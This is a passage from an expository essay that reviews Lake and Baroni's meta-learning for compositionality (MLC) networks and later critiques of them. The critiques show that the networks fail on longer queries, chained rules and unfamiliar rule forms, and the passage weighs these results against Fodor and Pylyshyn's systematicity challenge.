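Lake and Baroni gave the same test to 25 people, whose answers were correct 80.7% of the time. The best MLC network got every query right when it gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers according to their probabilities, it was right 82.4% of the time. The same transformer trained only on the 14 examples, without the practice episodes, got nothing right.

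In about a quarter of their errors, people translated each word into one circle, as if "fep" were a colour, and the network did the same in over half of its errors. But in a fifth of the training queries, Lake and Baroni had replaced the correct answer with an error like those people make, and they chose that proportion to match people's accuracy. The two accuracies, 82.4% and 80.7%, are therefore close largely because of the training. A symbolic model that was given the grammar and made the same kinds of error predicted people's answers just as well. MLC predicted people's answers better in a task where they guessed the meanings of unknown words without any examples, but for that task it had trained on other people's guesses.

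Lake and Baroni also adapted the method to SCAN and COGS by shuffling the meanings of words during training, so that "jump" might mean "walk" in one episode and "look" in the next. Errors on SCAN's "jump" split fell from 99% to 0.2%, and errors on COGS's lexical tests fell from 6% to 0.9%. The network still failed SCAN's length split and COGS's structural tests completely. To shuffle the words in COGS, they had to specify which ones were interchangeable, including 406 common nouns. This gives the network much of the knowledge that the lexical tests check for, namely that any noun can go where another noun can.

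### High accuracy on familiar patterns

A later critique examines MLC in much more detail. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, distinguish three levels of evidence that a network composes:

- Benchmark evidence, the weakest, is accuracy on a standard test set.
- Behavioural evidence comes from changing one feature of the task at a time, such as the length of the query, and checking whether the network still applies the rules in the examples.
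- Grammar-level evidence, the strongest, requires recovering an explicit grammar from the network's internal activity.

They trained their own transformer and an LSTM using Lake and Baroni's method, and also tested the three networks Lake and Baroni had released. On the standard set of 200 test grammars, the transformer got 95.2% of queries right and the LSTM 87.8%. Making the transformer larger hardly helped beyond a certain size, so the remaining errors don't come from a lack of capacity.

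Willkomm and colleagues then asked how new these grammars were. If "fep" repeats a word three times in one grammar and "lug" does the same in another, the two rules have the same form. When names are ignored, 178 of the 200 test grammars used a combination of three rule forms that also occurred in training. Another 21 combined familiar forms in a new way, and only one contained an unfamiliar form. Most queries were also short, and about three-quarters of the training queries used at most one function word. The 95.2% therefore mainly measures whether the network can fit new words into patterns it has practised.

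That is still a real ability. Going from "John loves the girl" to "the girl loves John" also requires fitting familiar words into a familiar pattern, so a network that could do this reliably would show a fair part of the behaviour Fodor and Pylyshyn described. The behavioural tests suggest MLC networks don't do it reliably.

### Longer queries and longer arguments

As queries grew from two to eight words, all lengths that occur in training, the transformer's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5%, and the LSTM's fell from 98.5% to 10.5%. At nine words, one more than the training maximum, the transformer's accuracy was 16.3%, and from ten words on it was below 1%. The correct answers never had more than eight circles, so unusually long outputs were not the cause of the transformer's failure.

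The transformer also made mistakes on inputs without function words. When given eight words that each stood for a colour, it only had to translate them one at a time. It did so correctly 98.8% of the time when all eight words were the same, but only 64% of the time when they varied.

Accuracy also depended on how a query of fixed length was divided. Willkomm and colleagues used a rule that, like "kiki", swaps the words on its left with those on its right. With seven-word queries, the transformer was right 74% to 78% of the time if one side was a single word, and 36% to 51% if both sides were longer. A system that had learned the rule should apply it equally well in both cases.

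In an independent study, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) found a similar unevenness in one of the released networks. They kept Lake and Baroni's examples but replaced the most complex query with 100 random ones, and tested each under every assignment of words and colours. The network got 51 queries right under every assignment, 24 under some and 25 under none. One query had the form "A surround B after B thrice", where B is the colour that the examples show only by itself. The network was right 62% of the time when B was green and 16% when it was yellow. Presenting the examples in random order raised accuracy for every colour, but accuracy for yellow was still much lower than for the others.

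Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, had earlier found individual episodes that the network handled badly. In the worst, which it got right 41% of the time, the only example of the word for "twice" also contained the word for "thrice":

A thrice twice → A A A A A A

Other examples show that "thrice" gives three circles, so "twice" must double them. The network often tripled them instead. Woydt and colleagues sampled the network's answers, which makes the errors it learned to imitate more likely to appear, but sampling can't explain such a low score. In the later study, the networks with that training averaged about 84% over all episodes when sampled the same way.

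### Two correct parts and a wrong whole

The most damaging result concerns a chain of two rules. Suppose f swaps its two sides and g leaves them in order, and let A, B, C and D stand for words and their colours. The examples show each rule alone and both mixtures of the two. Willkomm and colleagues checked that the examples leave only one correct answer to each of these queries:

| Query | Correct answer | Transformer's accuracy |
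|---|---|---|
| A f B g C | B C A | 100% |
| B C A f D | D B C A | 98.8% |
| A f B g C f D | D B C A | 0% |

The last query combines the other two. Its first five symbols give B C A, and swapping that with D gives D B C A. The transformer could do each step separately but never answered the combined query correctly in 5,000 attempts. Most of its answers were D C B A, as if g were another f. It made no mistakes on queries of the same length with f in all three places, so neither length nor the number of steps explains the failure. A released network trained only on correct answers also scored 0%, which rules out imitation of human errors as the cause.

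The transformer's accuracy depended on the chain. It did almost as badly on chains with f between two g's when g came before f in the hidden grammar's list of rules, getting 2.6% right. On the other three-step mixtures of f and g, its accuracy ranged from 26% to 99%. The network also has to answer without writing down intermediate results. If it could write down B C A and were then given the second step, it would nearly always finish correctly, much as the language model on SCAN succeeded once its prompt showed it how to split commands into steps. So the network seems able to perform each operation but not to chain them reliably internally.

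### Familiar patterns or general rules

Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the networks recombine forms they have practised and don't abstract the rules. A network that had learned the general idea of a rule could apply any rule that the examples made clear. To test whether the networks could do this, they changed one property of a rule at a time. This table shows how often the transformer correctly repeated the rule's examples, which were still in its input, and how often it correctly answered new queries.

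| Rule in the examples | Repeats the examples | New queries |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar: makes two to four copies of a word | 100% | 94% |
| New pairing of a familiar seven-circle pattern with a familiar word order | 100% | 95% |
| Function word comes first | 91% | 45% |
| Takes three arguments | 100% | 34% |
| Ignores its second argument | 100% | 31% |
| Makes a single copy | 38% | 6% |

The networks also kept to the output lengths they had seen in training, where each basic word stood for one colour. When the examples together implied that "dax" meant blue then yellow, every network answered "dax" with a single circle, even in episodes where it repeated all the examples perfectly.

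The 95% for new pairings is weaker evidence of recombination than it seems because, as Willkomm and colleagues point out, examples with single words can't distinguish these rules from some that did occur in training. Only the hidden grammar was new, and the network had practised the same visible pattern. In the row for the ignored argument, the released network trained only on correct answers reached 66%, so training on deliberate errors probably causes some of the failure in that row.

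Goodale and Mascarenhas varied the number of copies that a rule makes. The released network could not learn to repeat something once or nine times, although it had practised repeating things two to eight times. The failure at nine is weak evidence about rules, because these networks almost never produce more than eight circles. Accuracy also fell as the number of copies rose from two to eight, whereas Willkomm and colleagues found it steady at 94% to 99% when a query used the rule only once. The most likely reason is that Goodale and Mascarenhas placed the repetition inside longer queries, whose answers would often have needed more than eight circles.

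Their best evidence comes from new networks trained without rules of length four. Although these networks had practised lengths three and five, they could not reliably apply a rule of length four. Neither the limit on output nor a lack of similar practice explains this failure, and it is hard to reconcile with the networks having learned a general notion of repetition.

### What defenders can say

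Lake and Baroni anticipated some of these failures. They wrote that meta-learning works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, but won't by itself extend to kinds of episode the network hasn't practised. Willkomm and colleagues accept that this limit accounts for the failures with nine-word queries, function words in first place and rules with three arguments. But it doesn't account for the decline between two and eight words, the difficulty with two long arguments or the failed chains, which all lie within the range of training.

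Another defence is that people err too. Someone who gets a fifth of the simpler queries wrong might well fail on A f B g C f D. Neither critique tested people on its new queries, so we don't know how they would do. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better than the network, especially on the missing length of four, and argue that MLC's supporters should be the ones to test this. They add that human error doesn't excuse the mistakes of the network they tested, because it had trained only on correct answers and was supposed to represent competence without human slips. This seems right for a claim about systematicity, but Lake and Baroni also claimed that the network resembles people, and the missing human data matter a great deal for that claim.

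Russin and colleagues offer a more general defence. They distinguish the slow learning that sets a network's weights from the fast learning within an episode. The fast learning can handle combinations missing from the episode's examples because the slow learning has prepared it for problems of that kind. If human compositionality works in the same way, people too would be systematic only on the kinds of problem their experience has prepared them for. Lake and Baroni similarly suggest that children might sharpen their skills through practice, although they don't think children practise on anything like these episodes.

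The remaining hope is broader training. The released episodes are narrow, with 60% of the function rules producing the shortest permitted pattern, and Li and Webb found that networks form more abstract codes when their training data are more varied. Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional-ARC*, extended MLC to visual puzzles that require spatial reasoning. According to Willkomm and colleagues, their network got 87% of three-step problems right, but only 21% when training left out the demonstrations of two-step combinations. So the skill depends on practice at composing.

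More variety doesn't automatically help, though. When Goodale and Mascarenhas made all rule lengths from two to eight equally common in training, the network struggled to generalize at all. They also point to GPT-4, which had seen an enormous range of text but got only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task. That result is from 2023, so it is weak evidence about current models. Willkomm and colleagues argue that adding the failed chains to the training data would only make one more pattern familiar. They would be right if the network then failed on slightly longer chains, but it might not. They propose this experiment, which would directly test whether practice removes the problem or only shifts it to longer chains.

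### A grammar inside the network

Neither critique looked inside the networks. The nearest thing to grammar-level evidence comes from Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*. They trained a small transformer on similar episodes, in which each query used a single function, and it got 98% of the test episodes right. In one of their examples, the query is B S A, and the network knows that A is red, B is blue, D is pink and A S D is pink red. They traced the answer through groups of attention heads:

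1. Some heads label each colour with its word's place in the query. Red gets "third" and blue gets "first".
2. Other heads look at the worked example and label each colour in its answer with the place it came from. Pink came from D, the third symbol in A S D, and red came from the first.
3. The last head goes through the example's answer in order. The first label there is "third", so it picks the colour labelled "third" in the query, which is red. Then it picks blue.

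When Tang and colleagues swapped the position information for A and B, the last head switched from red to blue, as this account predicts. They could not yet fully control the network's output, because several heads do similar jobs.

This circuit works for whatever words fill the places, which makes it a rule over variables of the kind Marcus wanted. It also fits the idea that a network succeeds by putting new words into a demonstrated pattern. Each label refers to a single place, so the circuit would need another mechanism to handle a longer argument. That might be why the larger transformer had trouble with two long arguments, but Tang and colleagues studied a different network, and nobody has shown that the larger one works this way.

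For grammar-level evidence, researchers would need to recover all of an episode's rules from the network's activity, not just a single function. They would also need to recover the order in which the rules apply and show that the recovered grammar predicts the network's answers. A convincing check would be to alter one rule inside the network and see whether the answers change accordingly for every query that uses that rule and stay the same for all others. Even that would leave some doubt, because Willkomm and colleagues cite work showing that such interventions can succeed without revealing the mechanism a network uses.

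For the failed chains, the search would probably find no such grammar. A recovered grammar has to predict the transformer's wrong answers as well as its right ones. The transformer kept the two sides of g in order in the short query but swapped them in the long one, and no grammar in which g has one fixed meaning gives both answers.
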